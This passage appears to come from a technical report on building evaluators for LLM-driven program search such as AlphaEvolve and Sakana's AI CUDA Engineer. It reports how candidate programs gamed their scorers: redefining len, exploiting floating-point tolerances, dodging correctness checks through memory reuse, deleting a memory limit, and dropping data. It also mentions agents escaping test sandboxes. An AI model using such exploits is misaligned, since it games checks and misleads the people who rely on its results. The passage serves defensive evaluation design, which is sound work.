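In the circuit project, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU to reduce its area and power consumption. Even a rare fault would have been unacceptable, since engineers can't easily change a chip after manufacture. The final proposal had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call robust verification methods, which they don't specify. A common method in chip design is equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits produce the same output for every input. Trying every input is rarely possible, because a circuit with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8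 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

The TPU's designers also validated the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. Software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so Google may have gotten most of the same savings without AlphaEvolve.

### Overlaps below the tolerance

Evaluators for mathematical problems often have to deal with rounding. Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, so two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap slightly. Many evaluators therefore ignore violations below some tolerance. A search that maximizes the score will tend to produce candidates that violate the constraints by as much as the tolerance allows.

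For example, four circles of radius 0.25 fit into a unit square in two rows of two, and their radii add up to 1. If the evaluator ignores any overlap or overhang of up to 10⁻⁶, each radius can grow to 0.2500005. Neighbouring circles then overlap by 10⁻⁶, each circle extends past two edges by half that amount, and the score rises to 1.000002. The enlarged packing is invalid, but the evaluator accepts it and ranks it above the valid one. With 26 circles, the same increase in each radius would add 0.000013 to the score.

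Published results for 26 circles come from evaluators with different tolerances. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a related system, OpenEvolve's evaluator has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and AlphaEvolve's has none. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the paper that introduced Sakana AI's system, used OpenEvolve's evaluator for its main run and scored 2.635983283, beating AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276. The researchers repeated the result with AlphaEvolve's strict verification code and got 2.63597771, which is still higher, so the tolerance does not explain the improvement.

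ThetaEvolve also searched with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and notes that shrinking the circles afterwards gives a strictly valid packing. Subtracting 10⁻⁶ from each of the 26 radii removes every overlap and overhang that the tolerance allowed, and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. ShinkaEvolve's main result would still beat AlphaEvolve's after this correction. But records now differ by much less than 0.000026, so the correction could easily reverse the order of two recent results.

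### Conditions checked at too few points

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical to the search's performance and the quality of its results. One of their clearest examples is a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. A graph's edge density is the share of all pairs of points that are connected, and its triangle density is the share of all triples of points in which all three are connected to each other. The goal is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density.

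AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted the two densities of each graph, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The search tried to minimize this area, which soon fell below the known true minimum.

The straight lines had caused the error. At an edge density of 1/2, a graph can have no triangles, and at 2/3 the lowest possible triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119 because the curve of true minimums bulges upward. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Every graph it proposed was valid, but the lines between them included triangle densities too low for any graph to have.

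Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for all graphs. The minimum triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and rises at most three times as fast. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area below all these lines. In the example above, the value halfway between the two graphs becomes 0.222. This bound is valid but very loose, and adding more graphs tightens it. The search could no longer go below the true minimum, and it converged to the correct curve.

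A similar exploit appeared in the first problem the researchers tried, which involves integrals of a function. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the evaluator's approximate integration. The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. An evaluator can integrate these exactly by adding up rectangles, so the restriction would remove the need for approximation.

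For the problem of touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues anticipated that nearly parallel cylinders might appear to touch very far away, where numerical errors are large. To prevent this exploit, they had the evaluator require every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

If all the numbers in a solution are fractions, a verifier can avoid rounding altogether. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026) does this for the circle-packing problem. It gives the position and radius of every circle to 50 decimal places and treats each decimal as an exact fraction. Two circles don't overlap if

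(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²,

which takes only addition, subtraction and multiplication to check. With 325 pairs of circles and four sides of the square for each circle, there are 429 inequalities. The script verifies all of them in integer arithmetic, with no rounding or tolerance.

The radii add up to about 2.635983085, matching the current record on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings. ShinkaEvolve's score with the tolerance was about 0.0000002 higher, so the tolerance did affect the score at that precision. The exact check proves that a sum of 2.635983085 is possible, but not that it is the largest possible.

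Many problems involve square roots, sines or other quantities that fractions can't represent exactly. Interval arithmetic replaces each such quantity with a range guaranteed to contain it. For instance, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so its square lies between 1.9881 and 2.0164. This proves that the square is greater than 1.9 but doesn't show whether it is at least 2. *The number of touching pairs of congruent sphere packings in Euclidean 3-space* (2026) explains that the computer rounds each range outward at every step, so the final range is reliable but often wider than necessary.

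Intervals can also cover the values between test points. The sphere-packing paper proves a condition for every combination of two angles by dividing the combinations into 240² = 57,600 cells and using interval arithmetic on the cells. A bound for a whole cell covers every point in it, whereas testing 57,600 separate points would leave the values between them unchecked.

A verifier based on intervals needs a third outcome, undecided, besides valid and invalid. The verifier in *A Counterexample to the Exact Eight-Point Angular-Energy Conjecture* (2026) has to determine whether certain quantities are positive or negative, and it stops without choosing a sign if a quantity's interval includes zero. In a program search, the user could safely treat undecided candidates as invalid, but this would also reject valid packings whose circles touch exactly, because the interval for the gap between two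 touching circles always includes zero.

### A verifier that shares no code with the search

Exact arithmetic won't correct a wrong formula in the verifier. A second verifier, written separately, can catch such mistakes, as well as errors in a score that the program calculates for itself.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used a verifier that shares no code with the evolved program. The verifier checks with zero tolerance that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap, and it adds up the radii itself. It also shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding artefacts. Packomania accepted ten of the resulting packings as records, for between 101 and 114 circles. Their sums of radii were 2.4% to 5.4% higher than the previous records.

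The verification supports the claim that the packings are valid and better than the old ones, but it doesn't show that evolution was responsible for the improvement. Sander's results list all ten records as first broken by the seed program, before the language model had changed anything. Over the next 14 iterations, the combined score for all 12 tested numbers of circles rose by only 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98.

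Separate code is also not fully independent if the same person wrote both programs and misunderstood the problem. A different method can help. For a problem about the area covered by overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry library, then confirmed it by testing a dense set of points. The library and the sampling code are unlikely to contain the same error.

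### From a construction to a formal proof

An evaluator can run a program on only a limited number of inputs, so it can't prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. Georgiev and colleagues met this limit in their work on Kakeya sets. The setting is a three-dimensional grid of p³ points, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves one side re-enters on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible.

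AlphaEvolve evolved programs that could build such a set for any prime, and the evaluator averaged the relative size of the sets over many large primes. One of the resulting constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It has

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The best previous bound had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder.

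The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers then compared the formula with the sizes of the sets for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof but did not rule out an error.

To be certain that one proof was correct, they used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to translate it into Lean, a formal language in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. This was possible because the proof consisted mainly of long but fairly elementary counting arguments, and because Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, contained everything the proof relied on.

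The same approach failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the size of the set, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts. They checked this proof and a construction in five dimensions by hand.

A formal proof establishes only the statement as written in the formal language. If the Lean definition of a Kakeya set left out some directions, a smaller set could satisfy it, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician still has to compare the formal definition with the intended one. The theorem also gives the size of only one construction, so a smaller Kakeya set may exist.

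### What strict checks cost

Strict checks can make good solutions harder to find, because near misses score the same as any other failure. For the kissing number problem, Georgiev and colleagues instead added up the overlaps between spheres and had the search reduce the total. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

Rounding errors often keep such a total from reaching exactly zero. For this problem, a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact solution exists nearby. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere that give the correct average for certain polynomials, the evaluator accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of these sets appear to improve on known results, but Georgiev and colleagues describe them as high-precision candidates and leave the proof that exact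 solutions exist nearby to future work.

A penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh any increase in score from breaking the constraints. Suppose the evaluator in the four-circle example allows overlaps and overhangs but subtracts w times their total length from the sum of the radii. Increasing each radius by a small amount δ adds 4δ to the sum. It also adds 16δ to the total length of overlaps and overhangs, because four neighbouring pairs overlap by 2δ each and the circles extend past the edges in eight places by δ each. If w is less than 1/4, the invalid packing scores higher than the valid one. When Georgiev and colleagues packed hexagons and other shapes, they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap.

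Exact checks can also restrict which answers a search may propose. To count how often a set of lines passes through a set of points, an evaluator must determine whether each point lies exactly on a line, which it can't do with floating-point numbers. To make exact checking possible, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excluded arrangements that can't exist on such a grid.

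A rigorous check sometimes supports only a more modest claim. One task was to find the largest solid object that can move through a corridor with two bends. For the best object AlphaEvolve found, the researchers counted only the small cells of space that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84 for the actual volume. Even the lower figure is above 1.77, their estimate for the better of two earlier proposals.

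Strict checks are often slower. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, with a slower and more reliable one that used fractions. A user could run the fast verifier throughout the search and the strict one only at the end, but might find that all the top programs depend on the same rounding error. If the strict verifier were instead the last stage of the evaluation cascade, it would run only on candidates that passed the earlier stages, and would keep programs that depend on the error from becoming parents.

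## How is a candidate kept from tampering with its own score?

Even a strict verifier fails if the candidate can change it or give it false information. One AlphaEvolve program redefined the length of a list, so the evaluator's call to `len` ran the candidate's own code. The usual protection is to run the candidate in isolation, where it can't reach the scoring code, and let out only its answer.

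### One process for both

The easiest way to score a Python program is to import it into the evaluator and call its functions. The candidate and the scoring code then run in the same process (a running program with its own memory). Python lets code replace almost any function or variable in its process.

In FunSearch's published cap set program, the evolved function `priority` runs in the same process as `evaluate`. `priority` only has to return a number, but it could also replace the helper function that `evaluate` calls to check whether a set is valid. FunSearch's model never saw the scoring code, so it was unlikely to write such a program. A coding agent that can read the whole project is more likely to find this loophole.

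A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator may also be able to read stored answers or change the clock that times it. Some interference is accidental. For example, a candidate might fix the random seed so that its results are repeatable. If the evaluator then draws its test inputs from the same random number generator, those inputs will be the same every time.

### Keeping the two apart

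A safer evaluator for the 26-circle problem runs the candidate in a separate process and passes it only the number of circles. The candidate prints 78 numbers, the two coordinates and radius of each circle. The evaluator reads them as text, checks the packing and adds up the radii itself. If the candidate redefines `len`, the change affects only the candidate's own process.

The candidate has to return its answer as plain data. A file in Python's pickle format, for instance, can contain instructions that run when another program opens it, which would let the candidate run code inside the evaluator. The evaluator also has to check that every value is an ordinary number. Computer arithmetic includes a value called "not a number", which is neither larger nor smaller than anything. If a circle's coordinates have this value, a test for overlaps may find none, and the candidate can give the circle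 a radius of any size.

A separate process usually has the same access to files and the network as the process that started it. A container restricts this access by giving the process its own file system and, if the user chooses, no network connection.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Replacing the scorer's functions or variables | Reading or changing shared files |
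| Container without the scoring code or answers | Copying answers, editing the evaluator or the program database | Exploiting gaps in the scoring rules |
| No network access | Downloading a known solution, contacting other machines | Repeating a solution the model learned in training |
| Time and memory limits | Endless loops, exhausting the machine | Wasting resources up to the limit |
| Plain data, rechecked outside | False lengths, false scores | Exploiting gaps in the recheck |

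Network access matters even for a task as simple as circle packing. Packomania publishes record packings, so a candidate with internet access could download one, pass every check and receive a correct score without the search having discovered anything.

When a candidate exceeds a limit, the evaluator has to stop it and count the attempt as a failure. Otherwise a candidate can score well by crashing, as happened in the Gemini jailbreak search, where the evaluator counted missing responses as successes. Running each candidate in a fresh container prevents it from leaving behind changes that affect the next one.

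The recheck should use the evaluator's own copy of the problem. A separate process wouldn't have prevented the data-transfer exploit that Oved and colleagues found, because the evaluator relied on network data from the candidate. The evaluator should also control which tests run. In a search for better teams of AI agents described by Cheng and colleagues, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the full task.

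Running time is harder to recheck, because the output doesn't show how long the program took. The evaluator has to time the candidate from outside, on a machine where other work doesn't disturb the measurement. Cheng and colleagues had to isolate their load-balancing experiments for this reason.

Containers share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. Virtual machines isolate the program more strongly. No such barrier is perfect, and in several incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped the test environments that were supposed to contain them.

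### Who runs the evaluator?

In FunSearch, samplers run the language model, evaluators run and score the programs, and a database stores them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 samplers and 150 evaluators, with the evaluators on inexpensive servers. The system enforces time and memory limits. One search for a large admissible set took about two million programs, too many for anyone to read before running them.

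Romera-Paredes and colleagues present this division between workers mainly as a way to run many evaluations in parallel. It also keeps a running candidate apart from the model and the database. But in the published cap set example, the evolved function and `evaluate` are parts of the same program, so the division doesn't separate the candidate from its scorer.

AlphaEvolve's ban on modifying the evaluator protects the evaluator's code, but the redefined list shows that the ban doesn't control what that code calls. The user who writes the evaluator still has to decide which of the candidate's objects it can safely use.

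In Google Cloud's commercial version, customers provide the evaluator and run the candidates on their own machines, so they also have to isolate the candidates. If the evaluator runs on a company laptop, model-written code could get access to that laptop's files and passwords.

OpenEvolve users also supply the evaluator. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that the system receives each program as text and writes it to a temporary file for evaluation. This keeps parallel candidates from overwriting one another but doesn't restrict what a program can do when it runs. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenEvolve has no correctness gate, whereas ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs for further evolution. OpenEvolve users therefore have to make sure their evaluator gives invalid programs low scores.

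### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

Some tampering happens before the candidate runs, when the model changes code that was supposed to stay fixed. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made small edits. They give two examples but no exploit rates.

The first comes from Prism, a task of assigning AI models to GPUs. Each GPU has limited memory, and the program stored this limit in a variable. When the language model rewrote the whole program, it deleted the variable. Code that used the limit then raised an error, but the new program caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer applied. This kind of exploit is easy to overlook because catching errors is normal programming practice.

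The second comes from Cloudcast, the data-transfer task. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds paths through the network. When it rewrote the whole program, it could produce one that left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

Cheng and colleagues recommend small edits because the user can place code such as the memory limit outside the editable block. This protects the code only if the system enforces the block's boundary. CacheCraft's search edited the fixed selection function because OpenEvolve didn't check where edits were made. A complete rewrite can also be safe if the system accepts only the editable part. In FunSearch, the model writes a whole new function each time, and the system inserts it into an unchanged skeleton. The size of an edit may therefore matter less than whether the system restores or protects the surrounding code.

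Small edits are also easier to inspect, and they keep each new program close to its parent. But the search may have trouble reaching a very different design. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more variety. They advise the user to first remove any code that the search doesn't need to change. In Prism, for example, the user could move the memory check into the evaluator, where a rewrite of the candidate couldn't delete it.

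### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that ran into these problems on a large scale. It translates operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, then uses evolutionary search to make the kernels faster. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

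Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, as Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Outsiders then tested the published kernels and found that the problem was more extensive. In a statement reproduced in part on the web page *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked readers for pointing out that the system had found a way to "cheat".

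According to the statement, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, said it had strengthened its tests, and promised to revise the paper. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares the result to a student marking their own work.

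An evaluator's memory can expose the correct answer to a candidate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, ran the correct program before the candidate, so the candidate could extract the correct result. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a related exploit in which a program does no work and benefits from reused memory. Running the candidate first, on new inputs, would leave no correct answer in memory for it to find.

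The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times in new runs on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded contaminated tasks. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

This is broadly in line with an earlier estimate by Sakana's chief executive, David Ha. A Nikkei Asia headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes him as saying the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times. The 1.49 figure is an average from new runs, so it can't be compared directly with the original median of 1.34.

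For the revised paper, Lange and colleagues built a test system called robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, because a program that ignores part of the calculation may still give correct results for one setting. It also measures running time in several ways, because work on the computer's main processor can take up most of the measured time for a small kernel, and a single measurement may be a poor guide to the kernel's own speed.

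### What isolation can't repair

Sakana's system evaded the correctness check and also exploited a badly designed task. Better isolation could stop the first kind of exploit but not the second. A sandbox protects the machine and the scoring code, but that code can still reward the wrong thing. CacheCraft's program with the missing slice would have kept the whole cache no matter how it was sandboxed.

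*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives two simple examples from KernelBench. In one, the task is to apply softmax to a list of numbers and then take the mean. Softmax turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program can return 1/n without computing softmax. Its result is correct for every input, but its speedup doesn't measure how well it computes softmax.

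The other task is relu(x − 2), which returns x − 2 when x is greater than 2 and zero otherwise. If the random test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always zero. A program that always returns zero then passes every test and runs very fast, but it is wrong for any input greater than 2. Even if the evaluator isolates the program well, it has to test inputs greater than 2 to detect this.

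Other exploits produce correct output without doing the requested work. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen models call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never use it. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, found that the model sometimes copied the reference program. The researchers added strict rules to reject such answers. Rules like these check how a program works as well as what it returns, but each catches only the patterns its author thought of.

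*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the broader problem in thousands of runs by coding agents. It describes agents that improve an easily computed substitute measure while the real objective stays the same or gets worse. Testing on separate tasks can reveal this failure, whereas stronger isolation would still leave the agents scored by the substitute measure.

### A second agent as reviewer

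The forum post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* says, "Tests verify outcomes, not intent." A reviewer who reads the program may notice an exploit that its output doesn't reveal. In Vesper, the circle-packing system by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second coding agent does this review.

After the evaluator scores a candidate, the second agent reads its code. If the agent judges the program to be an exploit, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent.

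The review removed the programs that scored above ten billion, though a better evaluator could also have rejected them. Ishibashi and colleagues don't explain how these impossible scores arose. Coordinates with the value "not a number" could produce them if the evaluator didn't check for it.

Another possibility is that the agents edited the scoring code. Vesper's seed is a Git branch, or version of a project, that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. Each agent works on its own copy and can change any file in it. The separate copies keep parallel agents from overwriting one another's work, but they don't stop an agent from changing the evaluation code. Storing an untouched copy of the evaluator elsewhere and using it for the official score would protect against this.

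Ishibashi and colleagues report that 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates were flagged in one setup and 16.6% in the other. They report no false-alarm rate and no human check of the flags, so it is unknown how many of the flagged candidates were really exploits.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but flags 5% of the honest programs. The reviewer flags 16 exploits and 49 honest programs. The overall flag rate of 6.5% is close to Vesper's lower figure, but three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. Four exploits still get through, and one may be enough to take over the search.

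The review also uses part of the token budget. On the same budget, Vesper's stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the review than without it. The weaker model's best scores were lower with the review. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the extra tokens the review uses, but the weaker model produced only 3% to 8% fewer candidates. With two runs per setup, the difference in scores could be due to chance.

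Lange and colleagues use model-based reviewers earlier, before any kernel runs on a GPU. Three reviewers look for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results. In each round, the system generates eight kernels and tests the four with the most votes. The share of valid kernels for forward passes (the calculations that produce a neural network's output) rose from 55–70% to 80–85%.

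The reviewers' accuracy was 82% for compilation, 80% for memory and 73% for numerical results. The researchers tuned each reviewer on 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would have scored about 50%. With so few examples, the margin of error for the 73% figure is about 16 percentage points. These reviewers mainly had to find ordinary mistakes, and their accuracy on deliberate exploits could differ.

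Their mistakes are also less serious than those of Vesper's reviewer. If they approve a broken kernel, the system wastes a test but can still reject the kernel afterwards. In Vesper, the review comes last, so an exploit that passes it can become a parent.

A model that reviews code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, especially when one model does both, as in Vesper's runs with the weaker model. A false statement in a code comment could also mislead the reviewer, for example that the program has already passed a strict check. Because the search keeps programs that pass the review and score well, it can favour exploits that the reviewer doesn't recognize.

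*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a way to rely less on the reviewer's opinion. The researchers took three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's basic tasks and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write a test for each one it suspected. A person can check whether the test is fair and run it to see whether the kernel fails. If it does, they can add the test to the evaluator, which will then apply it to every later candidate.

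## Who turns the purpose into an evaluator, and can natural language do the scoring?

Before a search can start, someone has to turn a goal stated in words into code that scores programs. The first attempt is often wrong or incomplete. Users may leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention, or choose a score that doesn't reward partial progress. Bäuerle and colleagues studied a group of mathematicians doing this work. Most of them had a language model draft the evaluator.

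### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues first spent nine months with in-house experts, turning AlphaEvolve from a command-line tool into a web interface. They then recruited 11 mathematics faculty members and senior researchers from US and European universities, some of whom rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, unrestricted access to the system, and a shared channel to the developers during the three-month study.

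The researchers interviewed participants after three or four weeks of use. Two researchers independently labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then resolved their differences. The team also logged every experiment. Participants ran more than 2,300, an average of over 200 each, and published several papers on their findings.

The user starts a new experiment by typing a short description into a box. A configuration assistant then drafts the problem statement, the seed program, the evaluator, and code that draws a picture of each candidate's output. The assistant's prompt contains advice from the AlphaEvolve team on which set-ups tend to work. Most participants wrote only a brief description and expected to correct the drafts.

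In internal tests, neither the user's description nor the generated set-up was always right the first time. The interface therefore has a local test stage, where the user runs the code in a sandbox and looks at the scores and pictures before starting a search that could take days. Another language model, the critique agent, also checks the set-up for patterns that have led to exploits before. It reads the evaluator before the search begins, unlike Vesper's reviewing agent, which reads candidates during the search.

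Users found the critique agent helpful, but exploits such as the list with a false length were still common. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The agent works from a list of exploits the team has already seen, so it is less likely to catch new ones. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits it caught or missed.

Participants often started a search, watched its progress, and restarted it with a modified set-up. One participant working on a matrix problem began with short experiments and ended with runs of several days. One participant complained that asking the assistant to change one function in an evaluator sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code." A user who had approved the evaluator would have to check all of it again after a small edit.

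### Partial credit for hyperplanes

Bäuerle and colleagues quote a conversation in which a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team redesign a score. The participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space in two, as a line divides a plane. The search easily found a solution with n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with a hint from the participant, but then stopped improving. The team member thought the score was too sparse to show whether a new idea was heading in the right direction.

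The conversation doesn't name the shape, but the details fit a known problem about the n-dimensional cube. A six-dimensional cube has 192 edges, 32 in each of six directions. Six hyperplanes can cut them all if each one crosses the cube halfway along a different direction. A score that only counts hyperplanes is 6 for every solution with six, even one that is very close to needing only five.

The participant asked for partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that are close to five. The team member suggested favouring arrangements in which five hyperplanes cut almost all the edges. One way to calculate such a score is to count the edges that each hyperplane alone cuts, divide the smallest count by the total number of edges, and add the result to 5. In the standard solution, each hyperplane alone cuts 32 edges, so the score is 5 + 32/192, or about 5.17. If one hyperplane were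 needed for only two edges, the score would be about 5.01. Lower scores are better, so the search would favour the second arrangement as a parent.

The participant also considered rewarding arrangements that cut most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The team member then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete arrangements while still ranking complete ones first.

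As with the overlapping circles, the penalty has to outweigh any gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the search minimizes

k + w·m,

where k is the number of hyperplanes, m is the number of missed edges and w is the penalty for each. Adding one hyperplane for each missed edge completes any arrangement, using at most k + m hyperplanes. If w is greater than 1, the completed arrangement always scores better than the incomplete one, so the best possible score belongs to a complete arrangement. If w is only 0.01, an arrangement with no hyperplanes at all scores 1.92 and easily beats the standard solution's 6.

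Even with the right penalty, when five hyperplanes miss only two edges, there may be no small change that fixes the last two. Partial credit relies on a guess about which failures are close to a success. Bäuerle and colleagues don't say whether the new score helped.

### Do users find out what they want by running the search?

Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. They contrast it with ordinary use of coding agents, where users largely know what they want and have to communicate it. They argue that in open-ended research, users don't fully know how to describe their objective until they experiment. Intentmaking alternates with *sensemaking*, in which users interpret the results and decide what to change.

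The study gives good evidence that users revise their specifications, but less evidence that their goals change. In the hyperplane conversation, the participant wanted as few hyperplanes as possible throughout, and only the score changed. Another participant spoke of learning to specify the objective "in a way that it's actually what you want", which suggests that they knew their goal but found it hard to express. However, one participant let a search continue to see whether simpler solutions would emerge, and may have discovered a preference for simplicity only after seeing complicated results.

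Most of the evidence is qualitative, and the study had no comparison group working without the assistant or the critique agent. The researchers also built the interface they evaluated. They acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective, and that participants had no strict limits on computing. Users who pay for each search might restart less often and think longer before the first run.

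### When a model writes the evaluator

If a person writes the evaluator, the purpose text T affects only which programs the proposal model suggests. If a model drafts the evaluator h from T, the text also affects which programs are selected. A vague phrase can then do more harm than it would in a prompt, because the model's interpretation of it guides selection throughout the search.

For example, suppose a user asks for the largest set of points on a square grid with no three in a line. The assistant writes an evaluator that checks rows, columns and diagonals, but not lines with other slopes. The evaluator therefore accepts the points (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie in a line. The search will favour sets that contain such triples, since these sets can be larger than valid ones.

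A local test could easily miss this mistake. If the seed program returns only two points, a correct evaluator and the faulty one will give it the same score. The user would learn more by testing a few answers that the evaluator should reject. These tests don't require much programming, which matters because the assistant appeals to people who can't easily check its code. One participant said that without the assistant, "I would have never really gotten anywhere."

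*MEMENTO* (2026) also automates the choice of evaluator. Before the system evolves programs that control an agent, it evolves the evaluator. A language model writes several evaluators, and each one scores the same recordings of the initial program. Other language-model calls compare the results and choose an evaluator by majority vote. The system modifies the winner and repeats the process for a set number of rounds, then uses the final evaluator throughout the program search. Because all the recordings come from the initial program, the vote can't test how an evaluator will score the better programs, or the exploits, that appear later.

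### Language models as graders

A language model can also grade candidates directly. Novikov and colleagues include this option in AlphaEvolve for desirable qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to capture in code. The user can add the model's grade to the other scores or discard programs that don't meet a criterion.

When the grade is part of the score, the search rewards any change that raises the grade, including changes that merely appeal to the grader. A filter gives no reward beyond the passing mark, but an unsuitable program that passes by mistake keeps its full score from the coded evaluator. As with Vesper's reviewer, one such mistake may be enough for an unsuitable program to win. Giving the grade a very small weight, like the one FunSearch gave to tidiness, limits the harm, but this works only for a preference, such as simplicity, and not for a requirement.

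Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, states both the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in words. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, cite it as an example of a system that ranks hypotheses in tournaments judged by language models. Novikov and colleagues prefer code because running and scoring a program lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. They acknowledge that this excludes tasks that require manual experiments. A hypothesis about the cause of a disease, for instance, can't be scored by running it.

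In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether evolution can work with a language model as the only source of scores. In their system, MADE, a model first breaks the user's instruction into specific requirements. For a chart, one requirement might be that it has a title. A judge model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the candidate's score is the share it meets. The judge also writes comments that guide the next revision.

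On DevAI, a benchmark of software projects, MADE's best initial programs met 48.5% of the requirements, counting a requirement only if its prerequisites were also met. After three rounds of evolution, the figure was 61.9%, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. The written comments also seem to have helped. On a chart-drawing benchmark, the average score fell from 59.9 to 54.3 when Zhao and colleagues passed on only the numerical scores.

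But the number of DevAI projects that met every requirement fell from two to one out of 55 (3.64% to 1.82%). MADE's score gives every requirement equal weight, so a program can rank highly while missing something essential. The results on two other benchmarks are also hard to interpret because the same judge guided the search and supplied the final scores. Some of the improvement may come from candidates that fit this judge's biases.

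Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge gave a chart similar scores after they added noise to the image. This makes lucky scores less of a problem, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because a judge that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

### What happens to a judge under selection?

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) compared a judge's scores with the results of hidden tests that the search never saw. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard configuration from a widely used evaluation framework. Each run had 12 rounds of eight candidates, and the two best from each round seeded the next. Gozel counted the candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

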